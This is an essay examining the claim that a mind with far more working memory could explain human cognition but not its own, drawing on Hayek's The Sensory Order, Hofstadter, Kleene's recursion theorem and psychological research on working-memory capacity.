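# Would a Mind with Far Greater Working Memory Understand Us but Not Itself?

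## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Philosophers have long asked whether a mind can understand itself, and psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists now ask it too. One answer is a thought experiment about a being with a much larger mind than ours, and in particular far more working memory, the limited store of information that a mind can hold and manipulate at one moment. In this thought experiment, the being would see exactly how human thinking works, but its own thinking would be as mysterious to it as ours is to us.

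The asymmetry claim is that a mind of much greater capacity could fully explain human cognition but not its own. Here, "the larger mind" means the imagined being, and "the smaller mind" means the mind it studies. Self-opacity is a mind's inability to see or explain how its own processes produce its thoughts and actions.

The asymmetry claim is that the larger mind can fully explain us but cannot explain itself. The two parts need separate arguments, because either could be true without the other.

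If the larger mind can explain us, it may well be able to explain itself too, for example because its brain runs on the same principles as ours and it has worked them out. Similarly, a physiologist who understands how hearts pump blood understands her own heart too, without paradox.

If the larger mind cannot explain itself, it may also fail to explain us, because extra capacity may not provide what is missing. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that human minds cannot form the concepts needed to explain human consciousness. Summarising McGinn in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries compares us to an armadillo, which will never grasp mathematics however much evidence it gathers and however hard it studies. If the larger mind could not form those concepts either, our consciousness would baffle it as much as its own, and more memory would not change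 that.

### Four senses of understanding

How plausible either claim seems depends on what "understanding a mind" means. People use the phrase in at least four senses, and a being could understand a mind in one sense but not the others.

One way is to describe the mind's parts: its neurons, how they connect, and what each is doing at a given moment. Such a description can be complete and still leave out what we want to know. The physicist Steven Weinberg made this point about a glass of water, in a passage that the philosopher Paul Humphreys quotes in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A computer that followed every molecule in the glass would produce "a mountain of computer tape", but someone with the tape would still not know how to find the water's temperature or turbulence in it.

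Another is to predict what the mind will do, which can be possible even when we can't explain it. Humphries points out in The Transmitter that the past decade of artificial intelligence, from face recognition to language generation, has produced very good predictions with much less understanding. He thinks neuroscientists might one day repair any malfunction of the brain by prediction alone.

A third is to grasp why the mind works, which is what most people want from an explanation. In mathematics, a student can check every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true. Seeing why usually means being able to restate the proof in a few sentences and say which steps matter most. Similarly, someone who grasped why a mind works could say which features of the brain produce its thoughts, and what would happen to those thoughts if the features were different.

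Finally, understanding a mind can mean knowing what it is like to be that mind. Thomas Nagel argued that humans cannot know this about a bat, which finds its way by sonar, however closely we study its body and behaviour.

If understanding a mind means knowing what it is like to be it, the asymmetry is reversed. The larger mind knows what it is like to be itself by being itself, but it may never know what it is like to be one of us. The asymmetry claim is therefore a serious proposal only if understanding means describing a mind, predicting it, or grasping why it works, and it is not equally strong for all three. A being might have a complete parts list of its own brain, stored on an external device, and have no idea why the brain thinks. Most people who call a mind mysterious seem to mean that they don't understand why it works.

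### Opacity and the knower

Humphreys's term "epistemically opaque" is more exact than "mysterious". A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at a time t if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which run too many calculations too fast for any person or team to follow in practice. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on the use of simulations and machine learning in astronomy, likewise attributes this opacity to there being more relevant steps than a human can follow.

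Humphreys left fairly open what makes an element "epistemically relevant." *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a paper on explainable artificial intelligence, counts an element as relevant if the knower can cite it to explain another element or the system's overall output. The paper also notes that, by definition, a system is opaque only to a particular knower, and that its opacity is a fact about what that knower does not know. This matters a good deal for the asymmetry claim.

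Once we specify who is doing the knowing and when, the asymmetry claim no longer seems paradoxical. A person's train of thought can be opaque to that person but transparent to the larger mind, whose own thoughts can be opaque to itself but transparent to a still larger one. Humphreys wrote about machines, but an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) extends the idea to people. According to the essay, human minds are often opaque in this sense to each other and to themselves, since we can track the inputs and outputs of many of our brain processes without any access to what happens in between.

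The asymmetry claim needs more than freedom from contradiction. It says that the larger mind *cannot* explain itself, so it requires essential opacity. A larger mind that simply hadn't studied itself yet would be opaque to itself now, but might not be later. It is also unclear how strong "essential" is. *Solving the Black Box Problem* reads Humphreys's impossibility as practical, a matter of the knower's limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, whether the larger mind can explain itself may depend on how much time and equipment we imagine it to have.

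Humphreys's own remarks on proofs add a further complication. One mathematician may regard a step as essential to the justification, while another finds it too trivial to count. A more capable mind may therefore need to know fewer things about a process. If so, we cannot conclude that the larger mind is opaque to itself just because its thinking has a great many steps.

### From Augustine to Hofstadter

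The idea that a mind cannot understand the whole of itself is far older than the idea that a larger mind could understand ours. In *The Confessions of St. Augustin In Thirteen Books*, written around 400, Augustine was struck by how much of his own memory he could not survey. He concluded that the mind is "too narrow to contain itself", and then wondered where the part it does not contain could be, if not in the mind. He did not consider a larger creature that might understand human minds better.

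The best-known modern version is a saying of the American physicist Emerson Pugh: if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't". Pugh (1896–1981) taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology from 1920 to 1965 and studied ballistics and magnetism rather than the brain, according to the archival catalogue SNAC. Garson O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, a 1977 book by Pugh's son George. George put it at the head of a chapter on the mysteries of the mind and wrote in a footnote that he got it from his father around 1938. That footnote is the only evidence O'Toole gives for the early date. O'Toole also found two later texts, both from 1980, that credit the biologist Lyall Watson, but he had seen only fragments of them.

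Pugh's saying is about humans and their own brains. The economist Friedrich Hayek added the larger mind in *The Sensory Order* (1952), where he argued that a brain of a higher order of complexity might explain in detail what happens in ours but could not fully explain its own operations. The same would be true of any brain more complex than that one.

Douglas Hofstadter took a different view in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about self-reference in logic, art and minds. He suggested that it might be a mere accident that our brains are too weak to understand themselves, rather than the result of a limit like the one the logician Kurt Gödel had found in mathematics. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. A giraffe's brain is plainly too weak to understand itself, yet it closely resembles ours.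 The brains of giraffes, humans and unknown beings much smarter than humans probably all work on the same basic principles. Giraffes fall far below the intelligence needed to see how those principles produce a mind, while humans may fall just below it or even above it. The whole matter might be clear to smarter beings, and there may be no Gödelian reason why it should be obscure to anyone.

Like Hayek, Hofstadter imagined a being that understands human minds. In Hayek's account, the capacity a being needs to understand itself grows with the capacity it has. In Hofstadter's, the required capacity is fixed, and a being that has it understands every mind that works on the shared principles, including its own.

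Hofstadter later sounded less hopeful. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he remarks that our nature prevents us from understanding our nature. The Physics World review, *going loopy over consciousness*, countered that this holds only within Hofstadter's own philosophical framework.

Both halves of the asymmetry claim also appear in informal debate, sometimes on opposite sides. *Ask LW*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an argument that no physical system can fully understand itself, because it would have to do so with resources it already contains. The writer answered that one could build a much larger "co-brain" that consciously perceives everything the original brain does. The co-brain would observe the original brain, but the same argument would apply to the co-brain.

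### Why Pugh's saying is not yet an argument

A little notation shows what is missing from Pugh's saying. Suppose, as the saying invites us to, that a single number *c* measures how complex a brain is. Let *u*(*c*) be the complexity of the most complex brain that a brain of complexity *c* can understand. Write *h* for the complexity of a human brain and *L* for that of the larger mind. The larger mind can explain us if *u*(*L*) is at least *h*. It cannot explain itself if *u*(*L*) is less than *L*. The asymmetry claim is the combination:

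*h* ≤ *u*(*L*) < *L*

Pugh's saying means that *u*(*c*) is less than *c* for our brains and for any simpler ones we might have had. A simpler brain would not help us, because our ability to understand would fall along with its complexity. The saying does not cover brains more complex than ours.

Two invented cases show that Pugh's saying can be true whether or not the asymmetry claim is. In both, human brains have complexity *h* = 50 and the larger mind has complexity *L* = 200. In the first case, every brain can understand brains up to half as complex as itself, so *u*(*c*) = *c*/2. Humans can understand brains up to 25, which excludes their own, and the larger mind can understand brains up to 100, which includes human brains but not its own. Both claims are therefore true. In the second case, understanding grows faster than complexity, with *u*(*c*) = *c*²/100. Humans can again understand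 brains only up to 25, and any simpler brain would also fail to understand itself, so Pugh's saying is still true. But the larger mind can now understand brains up to 400, including its own, so the asymmetry claim is false.

The saying also asserts, without giving a reason, that *u*(*c*) is less than *c* even for us. Answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, the philosopher Richard Heck (2013) noted that a mind's attempt to study itself need not fail just because it is studying itself. Heck also noted that complexity can be measured in many ways, so a brain might exceed its own grasp on one measure and not on another. Heck did not think the pessimistic view absurd, since cats cannot understand calculus, let alone their own minds, and we could be in a similar position with our own.

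The word "we" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to one person or to a whole science. The blog post *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* predicts that a neuroscientist in 2050, or even in 2118, would still laugh if asked whether they personally understood the brain, however much the field had learned by then. If that is right, the field could come to understand the brain without any one person understanding it. A larger mind might work alone, or it might have colleagues to share the work with.

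### Cognitive limits and introspective limits

A mind can fail to understand itself because it lacks the relevant data, or because it has a cognitive limit that would prevent it from understanding even with all the data. For example, a reader who has every line of a very long proof may still be unable to understand it as a whole, because they lose track of the beginning before they reach the end.

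An introspective limit is a limit on the data a mind gets about itself through introspection, which means whatever access it has to its own states without observing its body or behaviour. Similarly, nobody can feel the pancreas release its digestive enzymes. The process is not especially hard to understand, but people had to discover it by examining bodies from outside.

A similar division appears in the literature on opacity. *Grounds for trust* (2019), a paper on why scientists may rely on simulations they cannot fully check, splits Humphreys's phrase "does not know" into two parts: lacking access to the steps of a justification, and being unable to survey them. Better data would help with a lack of access, but not if a reader already has every step and cannot keep them all in mind at once.

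Some barriers to understanding a brain come from the physics of observing it from outside, rather than from the limits of introspection. In The Transmitter, Humphries asks readers to suppose that a full account of the brain required scientists to record from a large share of its neurons while stimulating another large share, and that only light could do both. Brain tissue scatters light, and enough light to overcome the scattering would heat the neurons and change the activity the scientists wanted to observe. A larger mind that tried to examine its own brain might face the same problem.

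People who describe the thought experiment usually do not specify whether the larger mind lacks information about its own thinking or could not understand that information if it had it. Its thinking is supposed to be as mysterious to it as ours is to us, but part of our ignorance about ourselves may be like our ignorance of digestion. More working memory would not let anyone sense what the pancreas is doing, and it might also fail to let the larger mind observe its own workings. Instruments or a colleague might remove that kind of self-opacity. The asymmetry claim describes a limit on what the larger mind can understand only if that mind would still fail to understand itself when given a complete record of its own brain.

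## Must an explainer be more complex than what it explains?

In the last chapter of *The Sensory Order*, Hayek argued that no brain can fully explain itself. His argument would apply even to a brain with a perfect record of its own workings, so it concerns a cognitive limit. It starts from an account of what it means to explain something.

Lewis (2017), in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, traces the argument to a 1943 essay by Hayek. Some philosophers and psychologists wanted scientists to stop referring to people's beliefs and purposes and to describe human action in purely physical terms. Hayek replied that a brain could never produce a complete physical description of its own operations, so scientists would always have to refer to beliefs and purposes. He gives a longer version of the argument, with numbers, in *The Sensory Order*.

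### Explaining as a kind of sorting

In Hayek's theory, the brain is an apparatus for classifying things. A stimulus sets off an impulse in a nerve fibre, which sets off further impulses in the fibres connected to it. Two stimuli seem alike to us if they set off the same further impulses. Experience gradually builds these connections into a lasting stock of classes. Hayek compares this stock to a construction set, from which the brain assembles temporary models of particular situations.

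On this view, we explain an event by building a model of it from parts whose behaviour we already know. Suppose someone switches on the kettle and the lights go out. That person can combine what they know about kettles, heaters and fuses to work out that the heater partly caused the outage, and that the lights would have stayed on without it. Hayek counts building such a model as classification too, because the brain responds to a whole combination of elements much as it responds to a single one.

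Hayek proposes that a classifier must have "a structure of a higher degree of complexity" than the objects it classifies. If he is right, and explaining is classifying, then no mind can fully explain anything as complex as itself.

### Counting the kinds

Hayek thought it plausible on its face that an explainer must be more complex than what it explains, but he wanted a stricter proof, which required a way to measure complexity. He measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, ignoring any property the classifier does not use. He measured a classifier's complexity by the number of kinds of object it can respond to differently.

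Suppose a machine sorts apples by whether they are ripe, bruised and large. Each apple is classified in three ways, so its complexity is 3. The machine has to distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of apple, so its complexity is 8. If objects differed in 20 yes-or-no properties, each would have a complexity of 20, and the machine would need 1,048,576 different responses. In general, *n* yes-or-no properties give 2ⁿ kinds of object, and 2ⁿ is always larger than *n*.

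Hayek gives the number of kinds as 2ⁿ⁺¹ instead of 2ⁿ, and Gorazda (2013) repeats the error in *Granice wyjaśnienia naukowego, cz. II*, a Polish paper on the limits of scientific explanation. With three properties, that formula would give 16 kinds of apple instead of 8. The error doesn't affect the argument, which needs only that there are more kinds than properties. This is also true when a property can take more than two values. If objects differ in five properties with ten possible values each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 kinds.

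Hayek's first illustration is a machine that sorts sticks by length. It must be able to respond to many lengths, though each stick has only one. His second is a calculating machine that can display numbers up to 999,999,999. If we include zero, 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers add up to 999,999,999, and 499,999,999 pairs add up to 999,999,998. Counting the pairs for every total down to the smallest gives 500,000,000², or 250,000,000,000,000,000. The machine can perform all of these additions, but it cannot display how many there are. Similarly, a toy calculator whose display stops at 9 can add 25 pairs of different digits but cannot display the number 25.

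Hayek then applies the principle to the brain. He argues that we will never use our human brains to explain in detail how a human brain works in particular circumstances. That would take a more complex brain, which in turn could not explain itself in the same detail, "and so on".

He does not say how much more complex the larger brain would have to be, but his way of counting suggests an answer. Suppose the apple-sorting machine stands in for a human brain and either keeps or discards each of its eight kinds of apple. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to make these choices, so there are 256 possible machines. A brain that could tell them all apart would need 256 responses. A brain that could tell apart all the brains of that size would need 2²⁵⁶ responses, a number with 78 digits. For a classifier as elaborate as a human brain, the step up would be far larger. By this measure, a being with even a thousand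 times our capacity would not come close to explaining us.

### Two yardsticks

Hayek's proof is flawed because it counts the object's properties but the classifier's possible responses, and there are always more combinations of properties than properties. The apple-sorting machine needs only three detectors, one each for ripeness, bruising and size. Each detector can be on or off, so the machine has eight possible responses. It comes out as more complex than the apple only if we compare its eight responses with the apple's three properties.

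| What we count | An apple | The sorting machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no properties, or detectors | 3 | 3 |
| Possible combinations | 8 | 8 |
| Hayek's measure | 3 | 8 |

A real machine would also need a frame, wires and a power supply, so it might well have more parts than an apple has relevant properties, but the count does not prove that it does.

An earlier chapter of *The Sensory Order* gives another reason to doubt Hayek's proof. Suppose there are three types of event, with ten events in each, and the same result follows whenever one event of each type occurs together. An organism would have to learn 1,000 combinations separately unless it had already grouped the events into three classes, in which case it could learn a single rule. Hayek concludes that classification greatly reduces the complexity of the apparatus an organism needs. Yet in his proof he measures the apparatus by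 the number of combinations it can handle, as though a larger number always required a more elaborate apparatus.

His defenders could offer a better argument that uses the same measure of complexity throughout. The apple-sorting machine has three detectors, so it can register three yes-or-no facts at once. But describing what it does takes eight such facts, because we have to say whether it keeps or discards each of the eight kinds of apple. For a machine with 20 detectors, it would take 1,048,576. In this sense, a classifier is too complex for its own detectors to register.

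That argument shows only that the machine could not classify the whole of itself in a single act. People usually explain things piece by piece, writing things down as they go. Even Hayek's calculating machine could show how many additions it can perform by using its nine-digit display twice, because the number has 18 digits.

### One brain or every possible brain

The larger mind in the thought experiment has to explain human brains, and to explain itself it would have to explain just one brain, its own. Hayek's count applies to the much more ambitious task of responding differently to every possible object of a certain sort. An explainer would need 256 responses to tell apart all the possible apple-sorting machines, but it could record what one of them does in a list of eight entries.

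Hayek could reply that an explanation must also tell us what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understood the apple-sorting machine would know what it would do if one of its parts were different. This adds little to the task, because if we change one verdict at a time, there are only eight altered machines, far fewer than 256. He also points out that people who build a model must already know how its parts behave in other situations. This is true, but much of that knowledge can be reused in many explanations, so someone who knows how fuses work does not have to learn it again for each house.

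A list of eight entries is short, but a 20-detector machine would need 1,048,576 entries, and nobody could write down how a brain would respond to every possible stimulus. However, a system that does many things may still have a short description. Suppose the 20-detector machine keeps an object whenever it has an odd number of the 20 properties. Anyone who understands that rule can work out any of the 1,048,576 verdicts. How much we need to know to explain a system therefore depends less on how many things it can do than on how much pattern there is in what it does.

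Some systems have no short description. There are 2¹˒⁰⁴⁸˒⁵⁷⁶ ways to assign verdicts in the 20-detector machine, a number with 315,653 digits and far more than the number of short descriptions. Almost all of these machines therefore need a description about as long as the complete list of their verdicts. Hayek's pessimism would be more plausible if brains were like that.

A short description could probably capture only part of a human brain. The genome guides the brain's growth and is far shorter than a list of the brain's connections, so there may well be a compact account of how brains work in general. But a brain also stores what its owner has learned over a lifetime, including thousands of faces and street names, and there is no reason to expect a short formula for those.

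### What the argument assumes

Gorazda accepts that the argument works for a full explanation in Hayek's sense, but questions its assumptions. One is that the mind is a kind of computing machine, whose cells are either on or off. If cognition turned out to be continuous, or not to be computation at all, scientists would have to revise the theory. Another is that we can measure complexity. This is easy for an abstract classifier with a fixed list of properties. For a society, Gorazda argues, nobody knows which properties to count, or the smallest number of elements that could produce them. It is not obvious that anyone knows this for a brain either.

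Gorazda mainly objects that nobody needs a full explanation. According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, to explain something is to answer a particular question about it, and scientists do not expect to answer every possible question. Gorazda suggests that explanations come in degrees, and that they can be less detailed the closer the object is to the apparatus we explain it with. We can explain the motion of a solid body very precisely, people's decisions less precisely, and the mind's own apparatus only in general terms, perhaps so general that they would be hard to test.

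In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, Scheall also reads Hayek as treating explanation as a matter of degree. Scheall distinguishes the difficulty of collecting enough data for a model from problems with the model itself. A perfect brain scan would help with the missing data but would not fix a bad theory of the brain.

The philosopher Karl Popper objected to the theory of mind on which Hayek's argument rests. In a letter from December 1952, quoted in Birner's *The Mind-Body Problem and Social Evolution* (2002), he told Hayek that no causal theory of the mind could be true. He thought that a purely causal account could cover how people use language to express their feelings and influence one another, but not what makes an argument valid or a statement false. If he was right, a model of the brain as a sorting machine would leave out something essential, however complex the machine was.

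Hayek also assumed that we could not avoid the limit by explaining one mental process at a time. He thought each mental event owes its character to its relations with all the others, so fully explaining one would require explaining the whole mind. This may be too strong. In an earlier chapter he calls it a fortunate accident that events in the world do not all depend on one another, because this lets us predict some of them from a few facts. Parts of the brain might be separable in the same way. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, quotes a message from the neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster, who says connections quickly become sparser and weaker with distance from an active focus of sensation or memory. Although everything in the brain may be linked, many of the links seem to matter very little at any given moment.

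### What a brain can still know about itself

Hayek did not think minds were wholly mysterious. He distinguished an explanation of the principle from an explanation of the detail. Someone with an explanation of the principle knows how a certain kind of thing works. Someone with an explanation of the detail can also derive what a particular thing of that kind will do in particular circumstances. For example, a person may know how clockwork turns a pair of hands at constant speeds, but be unable to predict exactly how fast a particular clock will run once it is built.

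The difference is one of degree, and Hayek says that strictly speaking every explanation is an explanation of the principle. Usually we can add detail to a model until it comes as close as we like to the case that interests us. Sometimes practical obstacles prevent this. We may know exactly how waves form on water, but we will probably never predict the shape of a wave at a given place and moment on the ocean. Hayek hoped that science would keep pushing such limits back, but he regarded the limit on explaining our own brains as absolute.

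*The Sensory Order* is itself an attempt to explain the mind in principle. Marsh reports that, in Fuster's opinion, Hayek had only sketchy knowledge of neural processes, but his failings in detail do not undermine the general model. If Fuster is correct, a person can get the principle of the human mind roughly right without knowing much of the detail.

Hayek limits the asymmetry claim by allowing that the larger brain might run on the same general principles as ours. If it did, it would know in general how it worked, though it could not derive from the physical facts why it had one particular thought and not another. It would understand how a brain can produce thoughts at all, which is what most people find mysterious, so its own thinking would be less mysterious to it than ours is to us.

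Hayek also conceded that humans might one day build a machine that fully reproduced the action of the brain and predicted what the brain would do. He admitted that this might sound paradoxical, but they would need only an explanation of the principle to build it. He compared this to building a calculating machine, whose designers know the rules of arithmetic they have built in but not the answer to every problem it will solve. Similarly, a machine might "explain" (the quotation marks are Hayek's) a brain that its builders could not explain without its help.

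If humans could build such a machine, the larger mind could presumably build one to explain itself. The asymmetry would then hold only between minds without machines to help them. Even so, someone who consulted the machine might not understand the brain, since its output might be no more helpful than Weinberg's mountain of computer tape.

### A limit that is not about oneself

Popper thought that we could, in principle, come to know any part of the world by changing our point of view. Birner contrasts this with Hayek's view that our own mind is always a blind spot. But the counting argument doesn't treat one's own mind as special. Hayek says that no explainer can explain "objects of its own kind, or of its own degree of complexity". By this argument, a neuroscientist could not fully explain her sister's brain or her own. Two larger minds would get no further by studying each other than by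 studying themselves. The argument would also apply to a storm or an economy that was complex enough.

Even if Hayek's argument worked, it would show only that the larger mind is one of many things too complex for that mind to explain. To show that self-knowledge is a special case, he would need an argument that depends on the explainer and the object being the same thing.

Near the end of the book, Hayek says that the whole idea of a mind explaining itself is a logical contradiction. To explain what we know at a given moment, we would have to act on that knowledge and also know what had produced it. Lewis quotes the 1943 version, in which Hayek says that we would have to know more than we actually do.

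It does not seem contradictory for a mind to explain one of its own beliefs. A woman may expect rain and also know that she expects it because the barometer has fallen. A problem arises only if she must explain everything she knows at once, including what she knows about the barometer and how she came to know it, because each explanation would add something else to explain.

Hayek later linked his view to Gödel's theorem about unprovable truths in arithmetic. Gorazda reports that Hayek described the theorem as a special case of the more general principle that every conscious process depends on some rules that nobody can state. Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, argues that the connection between the theorem and Hayek's thesis about the brain is an analogy or a metaphor. The argument of *The Sensory Order* does not rely on Gödel's proof.

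### Can a model contain itself?

An endless series also arises in Hayek's discussion of science. A complete science would explain how our picture of the world represents the world. But our picture is part of the world, so the complete picture would have to include a picture of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Similarly, a perfectly detailed map of a town, painted on the ground of the town square, would have to show the square with the map on it, and on that map a smaller one. Hayek concluded that the idea of completing the task of science is a contradiction.

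The series is endless for a map that represents each thing by a smaller picture of it. Descriptions can work differently. Consider this instruction:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction will write out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The instruction is a complete recipe for itself, but the quoted words do not contain a further copy of themselves. This works because the writer uses the same words both as an order to follow and as text to copy.

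Computer programs called quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, work on the same plan. They print their own complete text without reading it from a file. Their existence follows from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Kleene's recursion theorem says that for any computable procedure *f* that takes the text of a program *p* and some further input *x*, there is a program *e* that gives the result *f*(*e*, *x*) when run on any input *x*. So if a computer can do something with the text of programs, some program can do it with its own text. One program could count the letters in its own text, for example, and another could simulate its own operation step by step.

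The mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that could reproduce itself. A simplified version has a builder, which can make any machine from a description on a tape, and a copier, which can duplicate any tape. Suppose it takes 1,000 symbols to describe the builder, the copier, and the controls that switch them on in the right order. We write these symbols on a tape and put it in the machine. The builder reads the tape and makes a new builder, copier and controls. The copier then duplicates the tape and puts the duplicate in the new machine.

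The offspring is complete, although the tape contains no description of itself. If it had to contain one, it would need more symbols to describe the first 1,000, then more to describe those, and so on without end. The machine avoids this by copying the tape without interpreting it. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) describe the self-reproduction of automata as just one application of Kleene's theorem in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*. They agree that no finite system can contain itself as a smaller part. But it can contain a description complete enough for it to simulate itself, although not always faster than it runs.

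The tape describes the machine's design. A mind also has a momentary state, which changes as it thinks, and a record of that state takes up room. Imagine a device with eight switches. Four do the device's work, and the other four copy their positions. Someone who sees only the four copying switches knows the positions of all eight, because the working switches match the ones they can see. So the device holds a full record of its present state without needing a smaller record inside that one.

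The device uses half of its eight switches to keep this record. If all eight did separate work, the device could be in any of 256 states, and no four of its switches could record which. The general form of this argument seems to me the part of Hayek's thought that is hardest to dismiss. If a system's activity has no pattern that would allow a shorter record, the system cannot use all of its capacity and also keep a full record of what it is doing. A larger mind would face the same choice. It could easily hold a full record of a human brain, but a full record of itself would always take up a large share of its capacity.

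### Having a description and understanding it

Von Neumann's machine had its own design on a tape that its designer wrote and put in; it did not discover the design itself. Calude, Svozil and colleagues credit von Neumann with seeing that the source of a self-description matters. They call a description "passive" if an outside agent gives it to the system, and "active" if the system obtains it by inspecting itself. A finite system can contain a passive description of itself, but in general it cannot obtain an active one.

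They give two reasons. First, testing a system can change its state, so answering one question can destroy the evidence needed to answer another. Second, no general procedure can work out the rule an arbitrary computing system follows from its behaviour. An outsider who could only feed inputs into a machine and watch its outputs would also face both problems, but one who could open the machine and read its program would avoid them. If the larger mind cannot understand itself for these reasons, it needs a better view of its own workings.

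Programs that print their own text refute the claim that no system can hold a complete description of itself. But such a program need not contain any analysis of its text, just as a person can copy out a page in a language they do not read. Self-printing programs therefore do not show that any mind could understand a complete description of itself, even if it were given one.

Kleene's theorem shows that a program can analyze its own text as well as print it. Any analysis that a program can perform on other programs can also be built into a program that performs it on itself. If some method of analysis were enough to understand a brain of a certain size and design, there would be no extra logical barrier to such a brain using the method on itself. The difficulty would be finding the method and carrying it out with the brain's available time and memory.

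## What would a larger working memory add to understanding?

Human working memory is very small, and psychologists have spent seventy years trying to establish how small.

### How much fits

The oldest way to measure working memory is to read someone a list and ask them to repeat it. In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller noted that most people can repeat about seven items, and that this number depends little on how much information each item carries. People can repeat about nine binary digits (ones and zeros) and about five one-syllable words, although a word picked from a list of a thousand carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit. Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, which are groups of items that people remember as one unit. People who know the agency, for example, can remember the letters CIA as one chunk instead of three.

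The usual estimate is now lower, because people who repeat a list can rehearse it under their breath and group the items. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Nelson Cowan (2010) estimates that the central store holds three to five meaningful items in young adults.

To measure that store, experimenters show people a picture too briefly for them to rehearse or group what they see. A person sees some coloured squares for about a tenth of a second, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and has to say whether one particular square has changed colour. Suppose there are *N* squares and the person remembers *k* of them. They answer correctly if the square is one of those *k*, and otherwise they guess, saying "changed" a fraction *g* of the time. A hit means noticing a real change, and a correct rejection means recognising that nothing changed:

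hit rate = *k*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*)*g*

correct rejection rate = *k*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*)(1 − *g*)

When we add the two rates, *g* drops out, which leaves Cowan's formula:

*k* = *N* × (hit rate + correct rejection rate − 1)

Someone who sees eight squares and scores 75% on both measures has a *k* of 8 × 0.5 = 4.

Some researchers still get figures closer to seven, and Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, tried to find out why. In their task, people learn to press a different key for each of nine visual features, then respond to figures that combine up to eight of them. People who did well on this task also tended to do well with the squares, but the new task gave an estimate about one unit higher. Morra and colleagues suggest that refreshing the squares in memory takes up one unit, which Cowan's formula doesn't count. Showing the squares for five seconds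 also raised the estimate, probably because people had time to group them.

Long-term memory may explain why people in other studies seemed to hold more pictures of familiar objects than plain colours in working memory. Park and Awh (2025), in *Contributions from Long-Term Memory Explain Superior Visual Working Memory Performance*, showed people six items at a time and estimated that they remembered 3.0 colours and 3.5 objects when each object appeared only once in the experiment. The estimate for objects was only 3.1 when the same eight kept coming back, as the colours did. People seem to have recognised the objects that appeared once partly because they felt familiar from having just been seen, and that feeling depends on long-term memory. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity gave no sign that people were holding more objects than colours.

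Psychologists also disagree about what the limit consists of. As *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains, some think that working memory has a few slots, while others think that it can hold any number of items, but each one less precisely as the number grows. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, proposes that the limit applies to bindings, the temporary links that record which item goes where. People in his experiments made more mistakes with longer lists of words, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely a word that wasn't on it. They remembered the words but lost track of their places. If Oberauer is right, a small working memory is a serious handicap for anyone trying to understand a mechanism such as a clock, because they need to keep track of which part drives which as well as what the parts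 are.

### How many things can interact

Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues directly tested people's grasp of relations in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics, such as which cakes people prefer, to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience interpreting this kind of data. The participants completed a verbal description to match each graph.

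Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If the preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes, two variables interact, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. If that difference between flavours is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact. Each further variable adds another condition and doubles the number of bars needed to graph the interaction, from four for two variables to 32 for five.

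Harder problems also have more bars to read, so Halford's group compared each three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that had the same number of bars in total, and each four-way interaction with a pair of three-way ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way problems. People did no better than chance on five-way problems. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a press release about the study, quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

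The participants could look at the graphs, so their difficulty was in relating all the data at once, not memorising it. But the study was small, and it used problems that people can't easily break into smaller ones, so it measured what people can do without one of their usual ways around the limit.

In the press release, Halford goes much further and concludes that we could not understand a five-dimensional world. This doesn't follow, because mathematicians prove theorems about five-dimensional shapes they can't picture, by giving each point five coordinates and working with equations. Anyone who can subtract can also calculate a five-way interaction on paper. Sixteen subtractions turn the 32 bars into 16 differences, eight more turn those into eight differences between differences, and so on, for a total of 31 subtractions.

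### Ways round the limit

Chunking can greatly increase how much a person holds in working memory. Few people could repeat the digits 101000100111001110 after hearing them once. But someone who has learned to rename each group of three, from 000 as 0 to 111 as 7, only has to remember 504716. After a lot of practice with codes like this, the psychologist Sidney Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, mention a man who could repeat about 80 ordinary digits after a year's practice.

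Their own experiments suggest that people can also form chunks within seconds. Participants saw up to 12 items, such as three colours, three characters, three locations and three shapes, and then had to recall each set in order. When there were pauses between the sets, people who remembered one item fewer from the first set remembered 2.77 more from the others, almost a whole set. When the experimenters mixed the sets together, people who remembered one item fewer from the first set remembered only about one more from the others.

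Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan explain this by supposing that working memory holds a few pointers to information in long-term memory, like cards in a library catalogue. One pointer is enough to keep track of a whole chunk, but to recall the chunk's contents, a person has to unpack it, and then each item needs its own pointer.

If that is right, chunking may not help much when the parts of different chunks affect one another. A mechanic can treat the engine and the gearbox as two chunks when only their overall outputs matter. But if a fault in one valve damages one gear, the mechanic has to think about the individual parts of both to see why, and working memory can hold only a few of those parts at once.

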